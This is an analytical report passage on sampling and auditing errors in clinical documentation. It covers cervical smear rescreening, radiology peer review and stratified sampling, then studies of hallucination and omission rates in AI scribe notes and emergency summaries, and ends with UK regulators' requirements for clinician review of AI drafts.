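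According to the CDC, federal inspectors rescreened at least 0.1 percent of a laboratory's annual volume, but never fewer than 100 specimens. The minimum keeps the audit useful at small laboratories. The sample had to include work by every cytotechnologist and pathologist.

The regulation also relies on the ten-percent review to judge individuals. Laboratories must compare each screener's results with their overall figures, and must reassess each screener's workload limit at least every six months, partly on the basis of this review. Whether ten percent is enough for that depends on how many false negatives it turns up. CDC gives the example of a laboratory that finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, then rescreens the other 980 and finds 5 more:

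false-negative rate = 5 / (5 + 20) = 20 percent

The CDC considers a rate above 20 percent a possible sign of a problem, and about 5 percent the lowest rate that manual screening can achieve.

Suppose two screeners each read 8,000 slides a year, of which 200 are abnormal. The poor screener misses 20 percent of these, or 40 slides, and the excellent one misses 5 percent, or 10. A perfect rescreener who reads 10 percent of the negatives will find, on average, four of the poor screener's misses and one of the excellent screener's. A year of results would usually be enough to distinguish the two screeners.

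*The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) used a trial of 25,124 slides that an automated instrument, AutoPap, also examined. Manual rescreening missed 73 percent of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening, and lowered the laboratory's false-negative rate by less than 1 percent. These figures include even the mildest category, atypical cells of undetermined significance. At the next threshold up, manual rescreening caught no abnormal slides, although there were few to catch.

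With that miss rate, a ten-percent review would find on average about one of the poor screener's 40 missed slides. It would find none in a third of years and in 58 percent of six-month periods. It would find at least one of the excellent screener's misses in about a quarter of years, so in some years the better screener would look worse. CDC's formula fails too, because if rescreening finds only 27 percent of the misses, the 5 extra slides in its example imply about 18 misses, and the true false-negative rate is about 48 percent rather than 20. Renshaw and colleagues concluded that routine rescreening cannot measure the accuracy of the first screening.

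A rescreener probably does worse than the first screener because the task is harder. The first screener has already picked out the easy cases. CDC lists the usual causes of a laboratory's false negatives, such as very few abnormal cells on the slide, or blood and inflammation that hide them. Fewer than 1 percent of the remaining slides are abnormal, so the rescreener also spends most of the day looking at normal slides.

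British laboratories took another approach, a quick second look at every slide that the first screener called negative or inadequate. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, dates the proposal to 1995. A second person would spend 60 seconds on each slide. Proponents preferred this to rescreening ten percent of slides at normal speed because studies had found it as sensitive in preventing false negatives. By 1999 all Welsh laboratories and 96 percent of English ones used some form of rapid review, though the time per slide varied.

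A quick look at every negative slide takes more time in total than fully rescreening ten percent of them. At the fastest pace the US rule allows, 100 slides in eight hours, a normal reading takes 4.8 minutes. Rescreening ten of every 100 negatives then takes 48 minutes, and a one-minute look at all 100 takes 100 minutes. But the ten-percent sample leaves out 90 percent of the missed slides. With rescreeners like those in the AutoPap trial, it would catch 2.7 percent of all missed slides. A rapid reader would catch as many per hour by finding about one missed slide in 18.

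Rapid review can also measure how well screeners perform. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a laboratory at McGill University where up to 15 cytotechnologists looked quickly at slides before the full screening. Over 16 months they covered 51,792 routine smears at 45 to 90 seconds each, and the laboratory used the results to calculate each screener's sensitivity. It left out smears from high-risk clinics because a pathologist always reviewed those. At least two Welsh laboratories tested the rapid reviewers by mixing known abnormal slides into their batches.

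### RADPEER and the reluctance to criticise colleagues

RADPEER, the peer review programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), began in 2002. It had collected about 41 million reviews by the end of the 2010s, as the title of *Forty one million RADPEER reviews later* (2020) indicates. When a radiologist reads a new scan and the patient has earlier images of the same area, the radiologist also scores the earlier report. On the current scale, given in ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ*, 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means missing a finding that a radiologist should make most of the time. The reviewer can add whether a miss is likely to matter clinically. Older studies used a four-point scale on which 3 and 4 were the serious scores.

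The ACR sets no benchmark for RADPEER scores and no minimum number of reviews, so groups set their own sampling fractions. One academic neuroradiology division requires its members to review at least 3 cases for every 100 they read. The sample is often not random. At one Pennsylvania practice described by Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologists choose which cases to review. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, warn that radiologists skip reviews when they are short of time, and that the skipped cases are probably the most complex.

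Their own pilot in Alberta tried to prevent this by having software pick the cases at random. The software assigned 2,241 reviews to ten radiologists, who completed 76 percent of them overall. One radiologist completed only 26 percent of those assigned to him or her. Some cases could not be reviewed because the old images were missing, but random selection loses much of its value if reviewers can decline the cases they like least.

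The radiologists in the pilot disagreed with 12 of 1,705 earlier reports (0.7 percent), and ten of the disagreements were serious. In six earlier studies that O'Keeffe and colleagues tabulated, reviewers disagreed with 2.9 to 4.4 percent of reports. The rate of serious disagreement was 3 percent in the oldest study that reported it and 0.2 to 0.8 percent in the others. At 0.2 to 0.8 percent, a department has to review 125 to 500 reports, on average, to find one serious disagreement.

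These rates look too low. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday error rate at 3 to 5 percent of reports, and O'Keeffe and colleagues cite blinded research in which radiologists disagreed on up to 30 percent of cases or more. They caution that research sets contain more abnormal scans than a clinic's daily work, which raises the disagreement rate because most disagreements are about missed findings. But reviewers also seem reluctant to mark reports down. In one hospital's programme, some reviewers gave a score of 1, which means full agreement, but criticised the report in their written comments. Within one institution, individual radiologists marked between 0 and 7.3 percent of reports as an understandable miss.

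Joseph Yacoub and colleagues at Loyola University Medical Center introduced a peer review tool that chose cases partly at random, hid the name of the radiologist who wrote the report, and took fewer clicks. According to Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies*, the 24 radiologists who used it reported serious discrepancies in 0.19 percent of reviews in the four months before the change and 0.93 percent in the four months after. Fourteen colleagues who stayed with RADPEER reported none. The radiologists' actual error rate had not risen fivefold, so most of the earlier shortfall must have come from how they chose and scored cases. The tool made all three changes at once, so the study can't show how much of the increase was due to hiding the names.

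Someone also has to settle disagreements, and one expert may not be enough. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which several subspecialists reassessed 25 serious discrepancies. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.11 to 0.20). In the Alberta pilot, a committee reviewed the ten serious cases and judged all of them to be real errors.

Some radiologists have concluded that random review is a waste of time. Jason Itri and colleagues compared a year of random review by ten abdominal radiologists with a year in which radiologists in the same department submitted cases they knew contained errors. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports that nearly 1,700 random reviews produced 44 minor discrepancies and nothing worse, while the 190 submitted cases included 94 significant errors and 36 major ones. This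 comparison is weaker than the one in pathology, because somebody had already found the errors in the submitted cases. It shows that the department had plenty of mistakes to learn from, but it doesn't show how many cases a focused reviewer would have to read to find them.

ACR's accreditation rules now allow a facility to run either a scored review that allows for random selection or a peer learning programme, in which radiologists submit instructive cases from their routine work, including good catches as well as mistakes. Peer learning programmes must keep this material out of individual performance evaluations, which removes one reason to hide errors. RADPEER QI, a planned successor to the older scheme, will combine the two approaches, according to ACR's *RADPEER* page. A department that chose only peer learning would have no estimate of how often its radiologists are wrong.

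### Combining focused review with an estimate of the error rate

CDC makes the same distinction for smears. Focused rescreening helps to locate a problem, such as a particular screener or practice, but only random rescreening can give a laboratory's false-negative rate or a fair comparison between laboratories. The choice of slides can greatly change the result. One teaching hospital in CDC's table of studies rescreened 3,962 smears, some random and some from high-risk patients, and reported a rate of 0.28 percent. When it rescreened 422 old smears from women who had since developed high-grade lesions or cancer, the rate was above 25 percent.

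As with the medication notes in the first section, a focused review gives a rate only for the group it covers. If 400 of a clinic's 2,000 monthly notes record a change of medication and 10 percent of those are bad, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2 percent (if the other 1,600 are all good) to 82 percent (if they are all bad).

A stratified sample fills this gap. The clinic divides the notes into groups, or strata, before anyone reads them, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its stratum:

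estimated error rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of all notes × error rate in its sample)

Suppose the team can still read only 100 notes and spends most of its effort where it expects errors:

| Stratum | Notes | Notes read | Chance of selection | Bad notes found | Error rate in sample | Bad notes in whole stratum (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication change | 400 | 60 | 15% | 6 | 10% | 40 |
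| All others | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 2.5% | 40 |

The weighted estimate is 0.2 × 10 percent + 0.8 × 2.5 percent, or 4 percent. The unweighted figure, 7 bad notes in 100, would overstate the rate by three quarters. Dividing each bad note by its chance of selection also gives 4 percent. A bad note from the first stratum represents 1/0.15, or about 6.7 notes, and one from the second represents 1/0.025, or 40, for a total of 80 bad notes in 2,000.

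The team found seven bad notes, where a simple random sample of 100 would have found four on average, but its estimate is slightly less certain. The single bad note found among the other 1,600 adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, which would have been 2 percent if the team had missed that note and 6 percent if it had found a second. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies from one sample to the next, is 2.1 points here, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of the same size. Reading 32 notes from the first stratum and 68 from the second would lower the standard error to 1.8 points, the lowest possible with 100 notes, but would find only about five bad notes. The clinic has to decide how much precision to give up to find and correct more bad notes.

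In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), a cytology laboratory tried a similar design on real slides. It sorted its 11 sources of smears by how often their results were abnormal, then rescreened all negatives from sources with more than 20 percent abnormal results and 5 percent of negatives from the rest. The false-negative fraction was 5.9 percent, compared with 3 percent for a random tenth of all negatives. The method finds more errors, but 5.9 percent isn't an estimate for the whole laboratory. That estimate would have to count each error among the low-risk smears twenty times as much as one among the high-risk smears.

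Weighting works only if every note has a chance of selection above zero and the clinic knows that chance. When a reviewer picks notes that "look odd", each note's chance is unknown and can't be calculated later. The same is true when radiologists choose their own cases or skip the long ones. The clinic must also be able to assign every note to a stratum without reading it, using facts such as the specialty, the length of the visit or a new prescription. A score from an automated judge could also define the strata, as long as reviewers still read some of the notes with good scores.

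### Which features carry over to model output

A pathologist who misses a tumour on one slide may well catch the next one like it, but a model is more likely to repeat its error. Suppose an AI scribe always writes milligrams instead of micrograms for one thyroid drug, a thousandfold error in the dose, and 200 of a hospital network's 200,000 monthly notes mention that drug. A random sample of 300 notes has a 26 percent chance of including any of them. A reviewer who reads just one of those 200 notes and checks the dose against the recording will find the error. For such errors, reviewing a few notes from each of many narrow strata, such as one stratum per common drug, is more useful than reviewing a larger number from a single broad one. The random part of the sample is still necessary because nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which a model goes wrong.

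Finding one error in model output can also protect far more patients than finding one in a pathologist's work, but only if someone looks for the pattern behind the error and doesn't simply correct the one note. After a missed tumour, the laboratory can find similar misses only by reading more slides. The US smear rule requires a limited search of this kind when a patient has a new high-grade lesion or cancer. The laboratory must then review all her available negative specimens from the previous five years. With the thyroid drug, however, the network could search its records for the drug's name and correct all 200 notes the same day.

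Because a language model is consistent, a faulty update can affect every note in the network at once, whereas a laboratory's twenty screeners rarely all get worse in the same week. Experience is also a poorer guide to choosing strata for a model. Pathologists chose their five subspecialties because people find them hard, and even then two of the five produced no major errors. A model may be reliable on a complicated diagnosis but get a unit of measurement wrong, so the strata should be based on the model's own record of errors and change as that record grows.

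The weaknesses of human reviewers in these fields carry over almost unchanged to clinical notes. By the time a quality team sees a signed note, the physician has already removed the errors that were easy to notice. The team is left with the harder ones, as a smear rescreener is, and may miss a similar share. Mixing in notes with known errors, as the Welsh laboratories did with slides, is a practical way to measure that share. Reporting a serious error can be awkward because it reflects on the colleague who signed the note as well as on the model. Hiding the colleague's name and letting software choose the notes would remove some of the awkwardness. Apart from the awkwardness, the same audit would include too few notes from each physician to judge them individually. If twenty physicians use the scribe, a monthly sample of 100 contains about five notes from each, and even a year's ten-percent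 review of thousands of smears could not reliably identify a poor screener.

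## Audits of AI-drafted clinic notes and emergency summaries

In the Davis pilot of July and August 2024, physicians evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own visits. This comes close to a five-percent check of real patients' notes, although the sample was not random. Taylor and colleagues report how many drafts contained each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Notes | Share of 356 notes | 95 percent interval | Notes with an error graded 4 or 5 |
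| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 14.3–22.3% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 8.6–15.3% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 6.7–12.7% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 0.4–2.9% | 2 |
| Any of the four | 114 | 32.0% | 27.4–37.0% | 19 |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, with the 356 notes treated as a random sample. Nineteen notes, or 5.3 percent (interval 3.4 to 8.2 percent), had potentially serious errors. Physicians reported more omissions than hallucinations, but they graded 22 percent of the hallucinations as serious, compared with 11 percent of the omissions. Errors graded 0 count as no concern, so the hallucination rate excludes the most harmless hallucinations.

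### How self-selection affects the Davis results

The organisers asked each physician for 20 evaluations, expecting these to cover most of the physician's outpatients on two days. That would have left little room to choose among visits, but the median physician evaluated only 11 notes.

The interval of 3.4 to 8.2 percent accounts only for chance, not for how physicians chose which notes to evaluate. If they skipped their longest visits, and the 7,189 unevaluated notes had serious errors twice as often as the 356 evaluated ones, the rate for all 7,545 notes would be 10.4 percent, well above the interval. If they instead chose drafts that annoyed them, and the unevaluated notes had serious errors half as often as the evaluated ones, the overall rate would be 2.8 percent, below the interval.

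The number of drafts per physician also varied widely, from 10 to 809, with a median of 169. A physician who evaluated 11 notes covered 6.5 percent of their drafts if they had the median number, but only 1.4 percent if they had the most. The pooled results therefore give occasional users more weight than their share of the notes warrants. Weighting each physician's results by the number of notes they produced, as in a stratified sample, would correct this but would not correct for the choice of visits.

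The result also depends on two assumptions from the section on sampling. If notes by the same physician resemble each other moderately (ρ = 0.1), the interval for predicting other physicians' results widens to between 2.9 and 9.7 percent. If the physicians, who worked from memory, noticed only 60 percent of the serious errors, the estimate rises from 5.3 to 8.9 percent. The pilot is good evidence that serious errors in drafts were not rare, but a hospital can't determine from it whether the rate was 3 percent or 10.

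The check added little work, because physicians had to read the drafts before signing them anyway and filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. The share of words they changed did not match their scores, and heavy editing can reflect a physician's taste in prose as easily as errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34 percent of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they evaluated. Family physicians changed a median of 8 percent, and at least one of their drafts scored only 1.8 out of 4.

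A later pilot in Hawaii also relied on clinicians to judge their own notes. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, they rated 494 of more than 25,600 notes, about 1.9 percent. Of those, 86.6 percent got one of the top two scores for accuracy and 4.7 percent got one of the bottom two. The form asked how accurate a note was on a five-point scale, and a clinician may give a note with one wrong dose a 4, so these figures aren't error rates. The vendor deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so anyone checking the ratings against what people said has to do it before then.

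### From errors per sentence to errors per note

Reviewers who check each sentence of a note against the transcript don't have to rely on memory. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes this way. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes, mostly from transcripts of mock primary care consultations.

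Two doctors reviewed each note, checking every sentence of the note for hallucinations and every sentence of the transcript for omissions. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. If the doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided. The doctors were paid £5 a note and had to pass a test on the labelling rules before starting.

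| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because omissions were measured against the sentences in the transcripts, which had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of any single error, since a hallucination was more often major. But the doctors found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a reviewer who looked only for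 invented content would miss most of the major errors.

A hallucination rate of 1.47 percent sounds low, but a clinician signs whole notes. The earlier calculation for twenty-sentence notes works for any length. If a share *q* of sentences contain an error, then for a note of *s* sentences

share of notes with at least one error = 1 − (1 − *q*)ˢ

Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 28.9 sentences, so the formula puts the share of notes with at least one hallucination at 1 − 0.9853²⁸·⁹, or about 35 percent. For major hallucinations alone, which were in 0.65 percent of sentences, it gives 17 percent. The table shows how quickly the share grows with note length.

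| Sentences in the note | 0.1% of sentences wrong | 1% of sentences wrong | 2% of sentences wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 45% |
| 60 | 6% | 45% | 70% |

To keep errors out of 99 percent of thirty-sentence notes, a scribe could get only about one sentence in 3,000 wrong.

A confused conversation or a bad prompt produces several errors at once, which violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and the doctors found 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Those 54 affected at most 25 notes and the other 137 hallucinations affected at most 137, so at most 162 of the 450 notes (36 percent) contained a hallucination. The share was lower if errors clustered in the other experiments too.

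The pooled rates cover 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, including one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so they also don't describe any one scribe. Changes to the prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 per 25 notes in one comparison and from 61 to none in another. Asgari and colleagues say that their best experiments had lower error rates than those published for human note-takers. However, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a rate as high as 11 percent of notes, and picking the best of 18 experiments favours lucky results. The human figures came from an earlier study with different reviewers. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus, a scribe company, and started from the prompts in its product, so they had an interest in showing that the prompts had become safe. They published the prompts, so others can test them on new conversations.

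### Emergency summaries in San Francisco

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 100 of 202,059 eligible visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They had two OpenAI models summarise the emergency physician's note on each visit. The typical note had about 800 words, and GPT-4 shortened it to about 235. The researchers developed the prompt and trained the reviewers on a separate set of 100 visits, so they did not tune the prompt to the test cases.

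Two trainee emergency physicians compared each summary with the original note, section by section. They settled disagreements by discussion, or by asking a senior physician to decide if necessary. They found hallucinations in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries, omissions in 47 percent and inaccuracies (facts that contradicted the note) in 10 percent. Only 33 percent had no errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo did worse. Its summaries contained hallucinations in 64 percent of cases, and only 10 percent had no errors.

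Asgari and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from the same month of 2023 as the San Francisco study, but their headline rate is 1.47 percent, compared with 42 percent in San Francisco. Most of the gap arises because the first rate is per sentence and the second is per summary. If a 235-word summary has about 16 sentences, the formula converts 42 percent of summaries to about 3.3 percent of sentences, a little over twice Asgari and colleagues' rate.

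Definitions probably explain much of what remains. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries were guesses at the missing words. Another 11 were specialist follow-up that the note did not mention. Others were standard advice about when to return to the hospital, which was often appropriate but not in the note. When Williams and colleagues excluded guesses at missing words and invented follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33 to 47 percent. Excluding the guesses is reasonable, because a working hospital would not remove words from its own notes. Excluding the invented follow-up is harder to defend, because a patient could wait for a rheumatology appointment that nobody has made.

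A senior physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. The average is a poor measure of safety, because many trivial errors can hide a few dangerous ones. Three errors scored 4 or higher, which meant they could cause permanent harm. In one, the model filled a gap in the note with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement. Even if the three errors were in different summaries, the rate would be 3 in 100, with an interval of 1.0 to 8.5 percent, which is wider than the interval for serious errors in the Davis pilot.

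In this study, hallucinations had a lower average harm score than omissions (0.42 versus 0.67), but doctors in the Davis and Tortus studies judged hallucinations serious more often than omissions. The guesses at missing words and the standard advice may explain the difference. A reviewer's priorities should therefore depend on the tool and the task. For emergency summaries like these, Williams and colleagues advise looking for invented content in the plan and for omissions in the physical examination and the history.

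These error rates are out of date. They first appeared in an April 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, and current models are far more capable than either of the two tested. A hospital choosing a tool today should measure the rate again, using a random sample and a separate test set as the study did.

### Physician-written notes as a baseline

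These rates don't show whether a clinic would be better off without the scribe, because physicians also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared AI and physician notes for 97 recordings of real visits in five specialties. They obtained two notes for each visit, one from the AI scribe made by Suki, their employer, and one from a physician who had the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from the relevant specialty, who also had the recording, rated both notes without knowing which was which.

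Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI scribe's notes and 20 percent of the physicians'. The comparison suggests that these reviewers would have reported about two-thirds of the scribe's rate even if physicians had written the notes, either because people also write things that nobody said or because reviewers sometimes label a fair inference as a hallucination. The same reviewers judged both kinds of notes by the same standard, so a strict reviewer raises both rates, and the difference between them is easier to interpret than either rate alone.

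The difference of 11 percentage points is uncertain. Its interval is about 2 to 20 points if the percentages refer to 194 separate reviews of each kind of note. But two reviews of the same note are not independent, and counting only the 97 notes of each kind widens the interval to about −1 to 23 points. Accounting for the pairing of the notes, which both calculations ignore, could narrow the intervals. The reviewers recorded only whether a hallucination was present, so the figures don't show whether the scribe's hallucinations were more dangerous. Overall, the reviewers preferred the scribe's note in 47 percent of comparisons and the physician's in 39 percent.

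The result also depends on the physician's task. Palm and colleagues asked physicians to write notes about patients they had never met, using a recording they could replay. Treating physicians know more about the patient but usually write from memory, so they might invent fewer details but forget more. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, clinicians who wrote notes from transcripts produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

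Other comparisons disagree on which notes are better overall:

- In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, which concerns notes for the team that takes over a patient's care, physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and on patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).
- In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the scribe scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians 34.6, but this was for only 18 pairs of notes, and the clinicians scored slightly higher on accuracy.
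- Reddy and colleagues (2026) had thirty blinded raters compare notes by eleven scribes and eighteen people on five standard cases. People scored higher on every measure, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*.

Longer, tidier notes can raise a scribe's total score even when they contain more errors. Counting serious errors is a better way to compare safety than scoring overall quality.

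The Davis pilot had no such baseline, and its form could not have provided one for omissions. The form compared drafts with what the physician would have written without AI, so a note the physician wrote alone would have no omissions by that standard, no matter how much it left out. To compare AI drafts and physician notes fairly, a reviewer would have to check both against the recording.

For a clinic, the most useful comparison is between signed notes written with the scribe and signed notes written without it. Suppose 5 percent of drafts contain serious errors and physicians correct 60 percent of those drafts before signing, which leaves serious errors in 2 percent of signed notes. The scribe reduces errors if 3 percent of notes written without it contain serious errors, but doubles them if only 1 percent do. The error rate in drafts therefore can't show on its own whether the scribe helps.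 A clinic can estimate the difference directly by including some notes written without the scribe in its monthly sample and hiding which are which, although at rates this low it would need thousands of notes to be confident.

### Audits from 2026

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes in a much newer audit. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched every note twelve times for different kinds of error and proposed 5,898 that seemed important enough to examine. Two AI models from different companies then compared each proposed error with the transcript and rejected it if they found any defensible reason to. A third model decided when they disagreed.

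Of the notes audited, 177 (31.3 percent, interval 27.0 to 35.6 percent) contained at least one confirmed error. The rate ranged from 21 to 42 percent between products, but this isn't a fair ranking because the products received the consultations in different ways. Some of the errors would be hard to notice in a finished note. After telephone consultations, two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened. In a consultation about chest pain, one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin when the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

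The scribes had no access to a patient record and sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. Excluding those errors lowers the rate from 31.3 percent to 24.8 percent. The rate also varied with the choice of consultations, from 13.5 percent to 43.4 percent across the four sets that Fox and colleagues combined. These consultations were not a random sample of a clinic's work, so the overall figure is not an estimate for any particular hospital.

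Fox and colleagues then changed only the reviewer's instructions. They had one of the reviewing models judge the same 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes under two standards. The model confirmed errors in 27.8 percent of the notes when told to reject an error whenever it could defend doing so, and in 96.5 percent when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

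Clinicians seem to be closer to the lenient standard. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also judged all 13 of the rejected errors mixed in with them to be genuine. Thirteen is a small number, and they may simply have accepted most errors they were shown. Still, the results suggest that 31.3 percent is nearer the bottom than the top of the range human reviewers would report.

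Two scribe vendors have found similar effects in their own products, according to Fox and colleagues. One cut its rate of flagged notes from 35.2 to 9.1 percent by accepting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. The other reported errors in 24.4 percent of notes with an automated reviewer and 6.2 percent with clinicians working unaided. Differences this large make it risky to compare published rates or audits from different clinics. The omission rates for the Davis drafts (18 percent of notes) and Fox and colleagues' notes (15.4 percent) are close, but one rate came from physicians working from memory and the other from AI models with transcripts, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

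For a clinic that reviews 100 notes a month, the standard for failing a note matters as much as the sample size. If reviewers flag anything they would like to change, almost every note fails, and the failure rate can hardly rise when the AI scribe gets worse. A narrow written definition of a serious error, with examples, keeps the rate low enough for such a rise to show. If the clinic revises the definition, it has to re-review some old notes, because new instructions to reviewers can change the rate more than a new model does.

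Chart summaries are harder to audit than visit notes because the source may be hundreds of pages long. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a summary tool from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, at a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automated detector checked 40,452 separate facts in 671 summaries and flagged 11.79 percent as hallucinations. That is about seven flags in a summary of about 60 facts. The researchers validated the detector against physicians on only five summaries, where the two disagreed on about 3 percent of facts. If all these disagreements were false alarms, roughly a quarter of the flags would be wrong, leaving about five per summary. The count is therefore tentative, though even five hallucinations would be a lot for a busy doctor to find.

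When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two summaries also often differed, with only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs having the same meaning. Auditors therefore need to check a saved copy of the summary the doctor read, because a newly generated one may be different.

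## NHS England's rule that clinicians review every AI-drafted note

NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, expects clinicians to review and approve whatever an AI scribe writes before anyone acts on it. The case for this rule is strong. Checking a random five percent of notes corrects about five percent of the errors at best. Clinicians who read every draft will correct more than that if they notice more than one error in twenty. They also remember the visit, and they catch errors before a pharmacist or another doctor sees the note. Each signed note also has a named person who is accountable for it.

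Full review is therefore very likely to correct more notes than a spot check. Whether it is enough on its own depends on how many errors clinicians notice, and they have missed a large share in experiments with AI drafts.

### What NHS England, the MHRA and the CQC require

NHS England published the third and current version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 29 July 2026. It updated the guidance on 18 November, according to *Who audits the AI scribe?*, a comment article in Healthcare Today (Fairweather, 2026). Organisations that adopt a scribe should ensure that users "review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". They should also appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and run ongoing audits of clinical documentation. NHS England wants them to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.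 The risks they need to reduce include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it.

On the same day in July, NHS England and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, wrote jointly to hospital leaders. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the two bodies state that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. They also state that hospital boards should make sure their contracts let them audit the product and deal with poor performance, including when the supplier updates the model.

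The MHRA classifies scribes by their intended purpose. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, five of which are not medical devices. These five transcribe or summarise a visit, organise the information, draft a letter or suggest billing and diagnosis codes, and a clinician reviews the output each time. But a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician checks the suggestions, and so is a plain summarising tool if its maker advertises that it guides treatment. Another device in the list saves transcripts without review and also orders tests by itself, so the list leaves unclear how the MHRA would treat a scribe that only filed unreviewed notes.

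Makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. These duties no longer apply to most scribes. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices to join NHS England's list of scribe suppliers. Developers certify Class I devices themselves, so registration involved little outside scrutiny before sale. The larger loss is probably the monitoring after sale. The list had 30 suppliers in October 2026. They also certify themselves, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* makes the local organisation responsible for all assurance.

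The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health services in England but does not approve particular products. Its *GP mythbuster 109* tells general practices that inspectors will look for human oversight of AI in the practice's audits, significant incident log or other quality improvement work. A practice could apparently satisfy this with an incident log alone, which contains only the errors that somebody noticed. The CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, adds that providers should monitor and evaluate AI outputs continuously.

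None of these bodies sets an audit size, a reference standard or an acceptable error rate. NHS England's July text gives 99.9 percent as an example of a target for a scribe's availability, but no figure for the accuracy of its notes. Fairweather, writing after the November update, also found no rule on how many notes to check, how often, or against what. He reports that NHS England has drafted 15 initial measures for suppliers, including hallucination and omission rates. In May 2026, NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed guidance on evaluation and monitoring as due for publication during 2026 and 2027.

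There are reasons not to impose one national error rate. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry and research group, publishes benchmark values for scribes but warns in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* against treating them as universal pass marks, because performance varies with the specialty, the patients and the workflow. The reviewer's definition of an error can also change the rate severalfold, as the audits in the previous section showed. These objections apply less to a minimum sample size, which follows from the error rate a hospital wants to rule out, and hardly at all to a reference standard.

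Without a rule, hospitals may audit AI-drafted notes as they have audited human-written ones. Fairweather describes local customs of checking five to ten records per clinician a year. If ten notes chosen at random contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent. These audits also mostly check whether an entry has a date, a signature and a plan, so a fluent note with an invented examination would pass.

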